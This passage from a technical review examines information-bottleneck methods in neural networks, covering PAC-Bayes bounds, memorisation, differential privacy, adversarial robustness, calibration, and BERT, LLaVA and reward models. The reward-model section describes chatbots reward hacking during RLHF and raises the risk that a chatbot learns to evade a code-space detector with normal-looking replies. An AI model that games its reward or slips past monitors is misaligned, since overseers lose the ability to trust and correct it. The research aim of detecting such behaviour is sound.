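Suppose P is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and a trained weight equals 0.5. The KL divergence between Q and P has the same formula as the VIB rate. The weight contributes 0.44 nats if it tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1.93 nats if it tolerates only 0.1. A weight that the network doesn't use contributes nothing, since Q can equal P.

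When P is the average of Q over all possible training sets, the average coding length is exactly I(W;D). Any other P gives a longer code on average, sometimes far longer. In one toy experiment, Achille and colleagues trained a one-parameter model to estimate the mean of 100 numbers. I(W;D) was about 4 nats, but the coding length with the best Gaussian P was between 4,000 and 5,000 nats. A figure in nats therefore means little unless we know which code was used.

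### What a short code guarantees

A short code limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The PAC-Bayes bound, which Achille and colleagues take from David McAllester, makes this precise. It assumes that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, and that β (above ½) and P are fixed in advance. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training examples,

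test loss ≤ [ 1 / (1 − 1/(2β)) ] × [ training loss + (β/N) · ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) ]

With 50,000 examples, a coding length of 5,000 nats and β = 1, the factor in front is 2 and the coding length contributes 5,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.1. The last term adds 0.00006 when δ = 0.05. The test loss is therefore at most twice the training loss plus 0.2, so if the training loss is 0.02, the test loss is at most 0.24. At 25,000 nats the bound reaches 1 and is useless, because the loss can't exceed 1.

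The bound applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q, and it assumes that test examples come from the same source as the training set, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to adversarial images or distribution shift. It is somewhat relevant to overconfidence, because a short code limits how far the test loss can rise above the training loss.

In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) tested how the information in a network's weights relates to ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, by penalising a coding length at different strengths. Test error was high when the weights held very little information, fell at intermediate amounts, and rose again when they held a lot. When the network was made larger, test error levelled off instead of rising again, so the information in the weights predicted overfitting better than the number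 of weights did.

### From the weights to the representation

Low information in the weights can also limit information in the representation. Achille and Soatto prove this for networks whose weights are multiplied by random noise. For a single layer, under some assumptions about the inputs, they bound the sum of I(X;Z) and a measure of how much the coordinates of the representation depend on each other. The sum is between 2.3 and 3.3 nats per coordinate if the noise is about 10% of each weight, and between 0.2 and 1.2 nats if the weights tolerate noise of about 130%.

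With several layers, only an upper limit on the information is available, and it can be very loose. For example, a layer with 192 outputs and 10% noise lets through at most about 630 nats, while distinguishing ten classes requires only 2.3 nats.

Trained networks normally have fixed weights and no noise, so their representations can retain unlimited information about the input. Achille and colleagues therefore define "effective information" as the information about the input that would remain in the representation if one disturbed the weights as much as the task allows. The network can't be relying on information that this disturbance removes. Using approximations that hold for small disturbances, they show that less information in the weights means less effective information in the representation. For this result, they measure the information in the weights by Fisher information, which is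 low when small changes to the weights barely affect the network's predictions.

The converse doesn't hold, because a model can have a very small representation while its weights store a lot about the training set. For example, the encoder that stores all 60,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures in its weights outputs only ten different codes.

Low effective information doesn't by itself make a network robust. Suppose a code is z = w · x, with w = 1. If w tolerates noise of 0.1, inputs of 2.0 and 2.1 give codes of about 2.0 ± 0.2 and 2.1 ± 0.2, which are hard to tell apart. If w tolerates noise of 1, the codes are even harder to tell apart, so the effective information is lower. But the deployed network has no noise, so changing the input from 2.0 to 2.1 changes the code by exactly 0.1 in both cases. The wider tolerance implies that the later layers didn't need such small differences to classify the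 training pictures, but it doesn't determine what they do with a picture that an attacker has designed.

What the theory promises is invariance to nuisances. A nuisance N is anything that affects the input but is independent of the label, such as random clutter on a digit. If a code retains all the information about the label, Achille and Soatto show that

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side is the surplus in the representation, so a representation with half a bit of surplus can contain at most half a bit of information about the clutter.

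They tested this by adding ten small squares to each MNIST digit at random positions. As they reduced the information in the weights, the code contained less information about the squares but just as much about the digit.

This kind of invariance covers only nuisances, which are independent of the label, so it excludes the hard cases. The pasture behind a cow predicts the label during training, so it isn't a nuisance, and neither is a faint texture that helps to identify cats. An attacker's change isn't a nuisance either, because the attacker chooses it to suit the image and its label. I(Z;N) is also an average over nuisances that occur in the data, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Neither paper tests adversarial attacks, distribution shift or calibration.

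### Training on random labels

Information in the weights should explain memorisation better than it explains other failures. If the training labels are random, no pattern connects them to the images, so a network can fit them only by storing them in its weights.

Achille and Soatto predicted how penalising the information in the weights, at β per nat, would affect the memorisation of random labels. With ten classes, storing one random label lowers the cross-entropy by ln 10 = 2.3 nats but adds at least 2.3 nats to the weights, which raises the penalty by at least 2.3β. Storing the label therefore lowers the total loss only if β is below 1. As predicted, a small version of the AlexNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels switched sharply from memorising everything to learning nothing as β rose past about 1, whatever the size of the training set. Two other architectures switched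 at similar values. With real labels, the network could learn the task without much overfitting over a wide range of β above 1.

They also trained on 30,000 pictures with various shares of the labels randomised, using a β low enough to allow memorisation. When all the labels were random, the network needed about 3 nats per example, not far above the theoretical 2.3. At 3 nats per example, the PAC-Bayes bound with β = 1 is at least 6, so it guarantees nothing. This is appropriate because a network trained on random labels can only guess on new pictures.

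Fischer ran a similar test on Fashion-MNIST but limited the representation. His ordinary networks always learned the random labels, starting after about 40 epochs (passes through the data). The VIB and CEB networks with ρ below 6 never learned them within 100 epochs. This suggests that limiting the representation can indirectly limit what the weights store.

The training process probably kept the network from memorising the random labels. A perfect optimiser would find a code for them at any ρ, because each training picture still has one fixed label, which puts such a code at the MNI point on the training set. But to memorise a label, a network first has to pick up details that distinguish one picture from another, and the penalty applies to those details before they are of much use. Longer training or a larger network might have overcome this.

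The threshold at which memorisation stops also casts doubt on a common cause, because a network can apparently lose the ability to memorise and still have at least two of the other failures. A penalty weight of only 0.0067 (ρ = 5) was enough to stop memorisation. With real labels, however, CEB at ρ = 5 was no more robust to attack than the ordinary network, and its calibration was nearly as bad as the ordinary network's even at ρ = 2, where the penalty is stronger.

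### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a trained model reveals about any one example. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single example, and let E be any set of possible trained networks. A training method is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and E,

P[training on D gives a network in E] ≤ e^(ε_DP) × P[training on D′ gives a network in E] + δ

Here ε_DP is the privacy budget, unrelated to the attack budget ε, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. A lower ε_DP means more privacy. For example, E could be the set of all networks that label a particular photograph correctly. If training without the photograph produces such a network 10% of the time, training with it can do so at most 74% of the time when ε_DP = 2, and at most 11% when ε_DP = 0.1.

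If δ is zero, the definition also limits the information in the weights about any one example to at most ε_DP nats for someone who knows all the others. For 50,000 independent examples and ε_DP = 2, this allows up to 100,000 nats in total, far too many for a useful PAC-Bayes bound. The actual total may be much lower, but the definition guarantees a low limit only for individual examples.

Networks usually get this guarantee from DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It changes ordinary training as follows:

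1. Compute the gradient separately for each picture in a random batch.
2. If a picture's gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

Clipping limits the influence of each picture, and the noise hides what remains. Both also change how the network learns and usually lower its accuracy, so comparing a private network with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of retaining less information. But the privacy guarantee depends on the noise multiplier σ, the batch size and the number of steps, and not on the clipping threshold C or the learning rate. Researchers can therefore change C and the learning rate while keeping the guarantee fixed. If robustness varies a lot among the resulting networks, the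 guarantee doesn't determine it.

### Private networks under attack

The first experiments found that private networks were easier to attack. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained small networks on MNIST, using σ = 1.3 and C = 1 for the private one. The private network labelled 96.5% of unaltered digits correctly and the ordinary one 99.1%. Under forty steps of PGD with a budget of 0.1, their accuracies fell to 60.9% and 80.4%. These are 63% and 81% of the networks' accuracies on unaltered digits, so the private network's lower starting accuracy explains little of the gap. The estimated average L2 distance from a digit to the nearest decision boundary was also about 16% shorter for the private network.

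Accuracy under strong FGSM attacks unexpectedly rose with larger values of C. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, attributed such gains to gradient masking, which some settings of DP-SGD cause unintentionally. They trained two kinds of network on MNIST with various values of σ and C, and attacked each network on 1,000 digits it had labelled correctly. Against some private networks of one design, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never fooled them on all 1,000 digits. But the boundary attack, which uses predicted labels instead of gradients, easily fooled the same networks.

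The table gives the size of the L2 change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to succeed on every digit, and the boundary attack's success rate with an L2 budget of 1. Rows with σ = 0 have clipping but no noise, and so no privacy guarantee:

| Training | LeNet, change needed | LeNet, boundary attack | Custom network, change needed | Custom network, boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.21 | 27.5% | 1.20 | 19.1% |
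| C = 1, σ = 0 | 1.11 | 38.0% | 1.41 | 19.5% |
| C = 1, σ = 1.3 | 1.06 | 38.5% | 1.37 | 21.6% |
| C = 10, σ = 0 | 1.12 | 41.2% | 1.38 | 17.0% |
| C = 10, σ = 1.3 | 0.83 | 57.2% | 0.45 | 86.9% |
| C = 10, σ = 3 | 0.15 | 91.5% | 0.50 | 93.6% |

Clipping alone made LeNet somewhat easier to attack by these measures, and the custom network mostly harder. Adding a lot of noise made both much easier to attack. The two rows with σ = 1.3 have the same privacy guarantee, but the noise is ten times larger when C = 10. With that larger noise, the change needed to attack the custom network fell from 1.37 to 0.45. The harm therefore came from the size of the noise in the updates, not from the privacy guarantee.

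Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that earlier experimenters had chosen poor settings. They took a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures and trained only a final linear layer on CIFAR-10. The private versions had ε_DP = 2. They tried one group of settings chosen for accuracy on unaltered pictures and another chosen for robustness at an L∞ budget of 2 (on the 0 to 255 scale). Accuracy under twenty steps of PGD is in per cent:

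| Attack budget | Private, robust settings | Ordinary, robust settings | Private, accurate settings | Ordinary, accurate settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7 | 94.3 | 92.9 | 94.6 |
| 2 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 33.2 | 59.6 |
| 4 | 68.9 | 53.6 | 0.2 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 39.6 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At a budget of 4, the best private network beat the best ordinary one by 15 points. AutoPGD gave the same 68.9%, so misleading gradients are a less likely explanation, though the comparison didn't include a gradient-free attack. But another private network with the same guarantee scored 0.2%. So privacy is compatible with robustness, at least for a linear layer on good features, but doesn't cause it.

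Loosening the privacy guarantee didn't reduce robustness either. The robust settings gave 68.9%, 70.2% and 71.1% with ε_DP at 2, 4 and 8. If retaining less about each example made a network robust, these figures should fall as ε_DP rises.

Bu and Zhang attribute the gain to clipping. In their theoretical example, a linear classifier separates a tightly clustered class from a more spread-out one. Without clipping, the spread-out class produces larger gradients and so influences the boundary more. Clipping gives every example equal influence, which can move the boundary to where it is more robust to attacks of a certain size. The noise makes the boundary's position vary but doesn't shift it on average.

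The guarantee in this experiment also covered only the CIFAR-10 pictures. Most of the weights were trained on ImageNet without privacy, so nothing limited what they retained about those pictures. When Bu and Zhang trained all the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 to recognise smiling faces, the private network's advantage disappeared. With an L∞ budget of 2, the private network with ε_DP = 2 scored 1.3% and the ordinary one 1.2%. Under an L2 attack, they scored 47.0% and 66.9% respectively. Bu and Zhang hadn't carefully tuned these settings for robustness.

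Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analysed how the noise in DP-SGD makes a network more vulnerable to attack. In their model, each picture has one patch with a feature of its class and one patch of random noise. Ordinary training strengthens the weights that respond to the feature. The noise in DP-SGD also pushes the weights in random directions unrelated to the class, which an attacker can exploit. The resulting extra error under attack grows in proportion to the DP-SGD noise and to the square root of the number of training steps. The noise that reduces what a network retains about its training set can therefore also make the network less robust.

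Experiments that start with robust networks and measure what they reveal about their training data don't fit the hypothesis either. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular picture was in the training set. Tursynbek and colleagues recount that adversarially trained networks are more vulnerable to these attacks than ordinary ones, probably because adversarial training keeps the network's answer constant in a region around each training picture. The most reliable method for resisting adversarial attacks thus seems to make the weights reveal more about the training set. Jamie Hayes has proved that adversarial training can increase or decrease this vulnerability, depending on the attack budget and the number of training examples, so robustness doesn't have to conflict with limiting what the weights reveal.

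### Corruption, detection and calibration

Tursynbek and colleagues found that the private network did much worse than the ordinary one on MNIST-C, which alters the MNIST test digits with corruptions such as blur and fog. Average accuracy was 74.7% for the private network and 90.7% for the ordinary one. The damage varied widely with the type of corruption. Under fog, accuracy was 27.0% for the private network and 91.6% for the ordinary one, but JPEG compression barely affected either. Reducing the noise from σ = 1.3 to 0.7 raised the private network's average to 77.4%. Lower accuracy on clean digits accounts for less than three points of the 16-point gap. These results come from a single small network design on an easy dataset, so it would be risky to assume the same for large pretrained networks.

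Privacy may be more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs when some of them are in the training set. An ordinary network can memorise a few strange training examples and then treat them as normal. As Tursynbek and colleagues describe the method, Min Du and colleagues trained autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it) with clipping and noise, and flagged inputs with a high loss. A network that can't learn much from any single example should still reconstruct the strange ones badly. This is a sensible use of the hypothesis, but the problem differs from recognising an airplane that was never in the training data.

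Clipping can harm calibration even without noise. Suppose a network with two classes is right on 90 of 100 training pictures and has only its overall confidence p left to learn. Each correct picture pulls the score up by 1 − p, and each wrong one pulls it down by p. The pulls balance when 90 × (1 − p) = 10 × p, so p = 0.9, which matches the network's accuracy. Clipping every pull at 0.1 limits the ten wrong pictures to a total pull of 1. The pulls then balance when 90 × (1 − p) = 1, so p rises to about 0.99 and the network is overconfident.

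Experiments also suggest that miscalibration in private networks depends more on training settings, particularly clipping, than on the limit on information. Zhiqi Bu and colleagues found that private networks with a low clipping limit were accurate but badly calibrated, while a high limit gave much better calibration with the same privacy guarantee and similar accuracy. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues identified clipping as a major cause of miscalibration in private networks for images and text, and largely corrected it with a private version of temperature scaling.

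Strong differential privacy does prevent a network from being robust and calibrated on its training pictures but much worse on new ones from the same source. The event E in its definition can be any event, including "PGD fools the network on this picture" or "the network is confidently wrong about this picture". Apart from δ, the probability of such a failure can therefore differ by at most a factor of e^(ε_DP) between a training picture and a new one. Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues developed this argument in 2022. The network can still be equally bad on both, and at ε_DP = 2 the permitted factor is 7.4, which isn't much of a restriction.

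### When memorisation helps

In 2020, Vitaly Feldman argued that a network sometimes has to memorise to be accurate, whereas the hypothesis treats memorisation as a failure. Real data often contain many rare kinds of example, each of which may occur only once in the training set. The network can't distinguish a useful representative of a rare kind from a mistake. If it ignores all such examples, it gets the rare kinds wrong.

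Suppose there are 10,000 rare kinds of garment, each making up one in 50,000 pictures and together 20% of the data. In a training set of 50,000 pictures, about 37% of these kinds appear exactly once. A network that learns the label of each single example and applies it to new garments of the same kind can correctly label an additional 7.4% of all test pictures, on which a network that does not learn from single examples would have to guess.

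Storing those roughly 3,700 labels takes about 8,500 nats, which adds 0.34 to the PAC-Bayes bound at β = 1. The guarantee gets worse even though accuracy improves, which is possible because the bound is only an upper limit.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang then looked for this effect in image classifiers. They defined the memorisation of a training example as how much training on it raises the probability that a network labels it correctly. They estimated this by training thousands of networks on random subsets of the training set. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, removing the most memorised examples lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Many of the memorised examples also closely matched a test example that the network labelled correctly only if it had trained on the memorised one.

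Differential privacy restricts this kind of learning. If two variants of a garment have equally strong features but one makes up 95% of its class and the other 5%, privacy noise adds 19 times as much error to Xu and Chen's upper bound for the rare variant. The harm can also fall on particular groups of people. Tursynbek and colleagues cite a gender classifier by Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues that, after private training, was much less accurate for black people than for white people. Pretraining on public data can help, but Xu and Chen show that it may not if the public pictures have different features. They also mention a 2026 analysis in which privacy noise improves generalisation when the data have very many dimensions, so the noise isn't always harmful.

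Whether memorisation helps depends largely on what the network memorises. *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) distinguishes incorrect labels from other memorised information, such as individual examples, facts or private details. Memorising incorrect labels makes little difference to test error in some special settings, but it does considerable damage in typical deep learning. When 80% of the training labels were noisy, networks memorised the noisy labels even with dropout or weight decay. Harutyunyan prevented this by limiting only the information about label noise that enters the weights, which also improved accuracy on new data. A general limit on information in the weights can't target incorrect labels in this way, because a correct label on a rare example and a wrong label on a common one may take the same amount of information to store.

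## Bottlenecks in language and multimodal models

Most of the experiments so far trained an image classifier for a single task. Developers instead pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, then train it further (fine-tune it) on a smaller dataset for a particular use. They usually add a bottleneck only during fine-tuning and only at one layer, where it limits what the layer passes on about each input but doesn't remove what pretraining stored in the weights. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the bottleneck only has to pass on enough to identify the question, and later layers can supply "Canberra" from their weights.

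### How much information an open-ended answer needs

With ten clothing categories, a code needs at most 3.3 bits about the label. If the label is instead a reply of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, the limit is about 1,500 bits, or 15 per token. The request determines far fewer bits than that, since most sequences of tokens are nonsense and much of a reply's wording is a matter of taste. But nobody knows how to calculate how many it does determine, so it is hard to tell when a code retains too much.

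Fischer's MNI criterion is also of little use on this kind of training data. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 60,000 different requests, each with a different reply. Identifying either a request or its reply takes 15.9 bits. A code that gives every request its own value is then exactly at the MNI point, whereas the same kind of code for Fashion-MNIST had a surplus of 12.6 bits. The criterion requires the model to predict every accidental choice of words in a reply, so none of the information in the code counts as surplus.

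A model probably cannot reach the MNI point over all possible requests. A reply such as "Yes" can answer many questions, but is a much more likely answer to some than to others. The same kind of overlap made the point unattainable in the example of the careless labeller.

For a model that accepts pictures, the information needed to answer also depends on the question. Many of these models place the picture before the question, and the code for each token depends only on the tokens before it. The picture's code therefore has to keep both the colour of a shirt and the number of people in the background, because it can't depend on which one the user will ask about.

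These problems are smaller when a language model works as a classifier, which is how the early experiments used it.

### Fine-tuning BERT with little data

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, applied VIB to BERT, Google's 2018 language model. BERT turns a text into a vector, and a small classifier predicts the label from that vector. They inserted a VIB layer between BERT and the classifier and, like Fischer and Alemi, left out its noise at test time. They tested for overfitting on small datasets and for accuracy on data from other sources.

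In RTE, one of the small datasets, the task is to judge whether one text implies another. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 67.9%, dropout 65.8%, weight decay 68.6% and VIB 70.5%. On SNLI, a much larger dataset of the same kind, VIB gained 2.7 points with 200 training examples. With 6,000 examples it gained only 0.4 points, and dropout did slightly better.

The gains on other data were larger. After fine-tuning on 6,000 SNLI examples, VIB raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 points across 15 test sets, while weight decay raised it by 1.0. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues think VIB removed shortcuts. Each SNLI example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote the hypotheses, and their writing habits often reveal the label. To test for this, they froze the fine-tuned networks and trained new classifiers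 on the hypotheses alone. The classifiers reached 53.7% accuracy with ordinary BERT and 36.7% with VIB, compared with about 33% for guessing.

This is what the hypothesis predicts for a feature that becomes redundant once the model compares both sentences. However, the new classifier for VIB learned from noisy codes, and the shortcut may be easier to find in the noiseless codes the network uses at test time. The experimenters also chose their settings using examples from each target dataset, which someone facing an unknown shift wouldn't have.

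Much of the benefit on the small datasets did not come from the information penalty. Setting β to zero removes the penalty but keeps the extra layers, and the network still achieved between 53% and 83% of the improvement, depending on the dataset and measure. On RTE, it scored 69.6% without the penalty. Adding the penalty raised the score by 0.9 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs without it.

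### Word-substitution attacks

An attacker can replace words in a sentence with near-synonyms, but can't make the tiny changes that are possible with pixels. TextFooler, a common attack, finds the words that most affect the classifier's prediction and swaps them until the prediction changes. In one case, changing "Two dogs play" to "Two dogs gaming" made BERT give a wrong answer.

*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds two terms to the loss to try to prevent this. The first is a bottleneck that limits how much each word's vector retains about the word. The second increases the mutual information between the whole sentence's representation and the vectors of selected words, excluding words that are very sensitive to attack and words that hardly matter. Only the first tests Fischer's hypothesis, because the second encourages the network to retain more.

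Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gap between I(Z;Y) on ordinary sentences and on attacked ones. The bound falls as the word vectors retain less information, but this doesn't guarantee robustness, because a small gap in mutual information can accompany a large gap in accuracy. In the earlier example with a large and a small feature, the attacker could flip the sign of the small feature every time. A code for that sign would then always indicate the wrong label, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 0%. The gap in information would still be zero, because reversing every prediction would give the right answer, so the code would still contain a full bit about the label.

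The bottleneck helped modestly in the experiments. On ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool models like BERT, ordinary BERT scored 26.5%, which is worse than guessing at random among the three labels. The bottleneck alone raised this to 27.7%, the other addition alone to 28.0%, and both together to 29.2%. FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that perturbs word vectors, also reached 27.7%.

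The apparent gains against TextFooler are much larger, but they depend heavily on which model was attacked. On SNLI sentences altered to fool ordinary BERT, BERT scored 0% and InfoBERT 36.7%. BERT's 0% means only that the attack worked every time. An ordinary RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, scored 56.6% on the same sentences. On sentences altered to fool RoBERTa instead, so that neither BERT nor InfoBERT was the target, ordinary BERT scored 44.9% and InfoBERT 45.4%.

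Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, ran a fairer test by attacking each defended network directly. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler in per cent:

| Training method | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 19.1 | 10.3 |
| InfoBERT | 31.8 | 19.2 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 29.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 45.3 |

In one benchmark, InfoBERT did better than ordinary BERT, but it only matched FreeLB on news and was clearly worse than FreeLB on film reviews. FreeLB++, a version of adversarial training introduced in the benchmark paper, searches further from the original word vectors and did much better than both InfoBERT and FreeLB. The paper classes InfoBERT as a form of adversarial training, so InfoBERT's gains may not come from the bottleneck.

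InfoBERT did worse on a broader test by a group that included several of its inventors. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) combined 14 attack methods and had people check the automatically altered sentences, because around 90% of them changed the meaning or misled human readers too. Ordinary RoBERTa scored 50.2% and InfoBERT 46.0%, even though the experimenters tried several settings for InfoBERT and reported the best result. InfoBERT was also less accurate on unaltered text. As with CEB on images, the early advantage disappeared under different attacks.

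### Multimodal models under shifted inputs

A multimodal language model accepts pictures as well as text. Oh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning*, added a bottleneck to LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures. Their method, Vittle, works inside a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. After the 24th layer, a small network turns each token's vector z into a mean and a spread, and draws a noisy code z̃ from them. The next layer receives the average of the two:

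ẑ = (z + z̃) / 2

The loss is the usual cross-entropy of the reply plus the VIB rate of z̃. The shared code distribution is either a standard Gaussian or one the network learns.

Vittle averages the original vector z with its bottlenecked version z̃, so the later layers would still receive z/2 plus noise even if the penalty turned z̃ into pure noise. The penalty also doesn't limit how large z can be. The average rate is therefore not an upper bound on the information that reaches the later layers, as it is for the classifier in ordinary VIB, and a good result for Vittle is only indirect evidence that retaining less information helps.

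Oh and colleagues tested whether the model's replies stay good when the input changes. They altered a set of pictures and questions in 27 ways, such as changing the brightness or adding typos, and had GPT-4o grade the replies. The baselines included weight decay and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small low-rank changes to its weights. Higher scores are better:

| Training method | Unaltered | Altered pictures | Altered text | Both altered |
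|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 62.3 |
| Weight decay | 74.1 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 59.5 |
| LoRA | 73.4 | 70.4 | 62.7 | 39.7 |
| Vittle, learned Gaussian | 76.7 | 73.9 | 73.0 | 62.7 |
| Vittle, standard Gaussian | 76.1 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 64.4 |

With the standard Gaussian, Vittle lost 1.7 points on unaltered inputs and gained 0.8 to 2.1 on altered ones. Unlike CEB's gains on corrupted photographs, Vittle's can't come simply from better performance on unaltered inputs. Weight decay and LoRA didn't produce the same pattern, so not every restriction on training has this effect.

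However, both baselines restrict the weights, while Vittle adds a layer and noise. A closer control would keep the layer and noise but drop the penalty. This control matters because extra layers or noise alone produced much of the gain in the BERT and SimCLR experiments.

Vittle's codes for unaltered and altered inputs overlapped more. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) between them fell from 0.068 to 0.047. This supports the idea that the method makes representations more stable, but it doesn't measure how much information they retain.

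Oh and colleagues also tested object hallucination, in which a model reports something that isn't in the picture. Vittle was more accurate than ordinary training on all nine kinds of altered picture. But two methods that instead train the model to retain more visual information also reduced hallucination, although they did less well on open-ended questions. If retaining less information and retaining more both help, surplus information is unlikely to be the main cause of these hallucinations.

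### Reward models and unfamiliar replies

Developers often fine-tune a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score r:

probability that people prefer reply 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the reward model gives the first reply a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then train the chatbot to write replies with high scores.

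The chatbot may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. For example, if people happened to prefer longer replies in the training data, the reward model may overrate length, and the chatbot may become long-winded. Reward hacking resembles an adversarial attack because training searches for replies that the reward model overrates. It also involves a distribution shift because the replies drift away from the ones people compared.

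*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts a bottleneck in the reward model. The label is only which of two replies people preferred, at most one bit per comparison, so the necessary information is easier to define than when the label is a whole reply. The paper's stated objective penalises the residual information I(X;Z|Y), as CEB does. But the penalty it computes compares each reply's code with one shared Gaussian, as in VIB, so it also penalises information about the preference.

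To measure reward hacking, the InfoRM experiments used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model ranked pairs of replies, a smaller reward model learned from these rankings, and a chatbot was trained to score well on the smaller model. With an ordinary reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the gold score eventually fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, a sign of reward hacking. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when the experimenters reversed a quarter of the rankings.

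The other baselines in this simulation were an ensemble of reward models and a penalty on the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. Neither adds noise, dropout or stronger weight decay to a single reward model, so ordinary regularisation could explain some of InfoRM's advantage. This is a particular concern with the reversed rankings, because any method that makes wrong labels harder to memorise might help there.

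The bottleneck may also help detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues found that when a chatbot started to exploit the reward model, many of its replies became outliers in the code space. They didn't see this with an ordinary reward model. They designed an index of how far the chatbot's replies have moved from its earlier ones, which developers could use to decide when to stop training.

A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), measures how unusual each reply is by the Mahalanobis distance:

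distance = √( (z − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − m) )

Here z is the reply's code, and m and C are the mean and covariance of the codes for replies that the chatbot wrote before reinforcement learning. The distance accounts for how much the codes normally vary in each direction. Suppose the codes have a standard deviation of 1 in one coordinate and 0.1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. A reply that differs from the mean by 1 in only the first coordinate has a distance of 1, while the same difference in only the second gives a distance of 10. Replies that GPT-4 judged to be reward hacking had much larger distances than replies from before reinforcement learning or normal replies from after it.

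This is the same idea as using the VIB rate to detect unfamiliar pictures, and it has a similar weakness. If developers trained the chatbot to keep this distance small, it might learn to exploit the reward model with replies that look normal in the code space.

### Confidence, hallucination and scale

Fine-tuning on a small dataset often makes a language model overconfident. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, address this by adding a bottleneck to an existing method called evidential deep learning. For a multiple-choice question, the model gives each option an amount of evidence, and its confidence in an option is

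(evidence for the option + 1) / (total evidence + K)

where K is the number of options. With four options, 16 units of evidence for A and none for the others, the confidence in A is 17/20, or 85%. Ordinary evidential training doesn't limit the evidence for the correct option, which can make the model overconfident. The bottleneck adds noise to the scores that determine the evidence and penalises the information they contain. Since it acts on the model's final scores, it is closer to a direct limit on confidence than to a limit on what the model retains about the question.

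McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, repeated this work with Llama3-8B and still found good calibration, but the detection of unfamiliar questions was much weaker than reported. The detection score, vacuity, is K divided by the sum of total evidence and K, where K is the number of answer options, so it is high when the model has little evidence. The published code counted four options for the familiar questions and five for most of the unfamiliar ones, although nearly all the questions in two of the unfamiliar collections had only four. In the example above, a fifth option with no evidence raises the vacuity from 4/20 to 5/21, so the question looks less familiar even though the model's evidence hasn't changed.

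McNamara reran the code with four options throughout. The table gives the AUROC in per cent:

| Unfamiliar questions | Bottleneck, five options counted | Bottleneck, four options counted | No bottleneck, four options counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 96.1 | 59.6 | 54.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 96.7 | 67.0 | 60.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 94.1 | 59.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU mathematics | 97.9 | 86.5 | 91.8 |

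With the correct count, the bottleneck did better on the two science collections and worse on the other two. The mathematics questions were the most clearly unfamiliar, because the familiar questions were also about science. The bottleneck did worse on the mathematics questions in McNamara's own implementation too (72.3% compared with 89.8%). Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

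There seems to be no 2026 study that trains a language model with a bottleneck to stop it from stating false facts. It isn't obvious that a bottleneck would help. Compressing the question won't give a model a fact it lacks, although a bottleneck might make the model less confident in its guess.

Evidence from models as large as today's leading ones is also hard to find. The largest model in these studies is a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, on which Oh and colleagues also tested Vittle.
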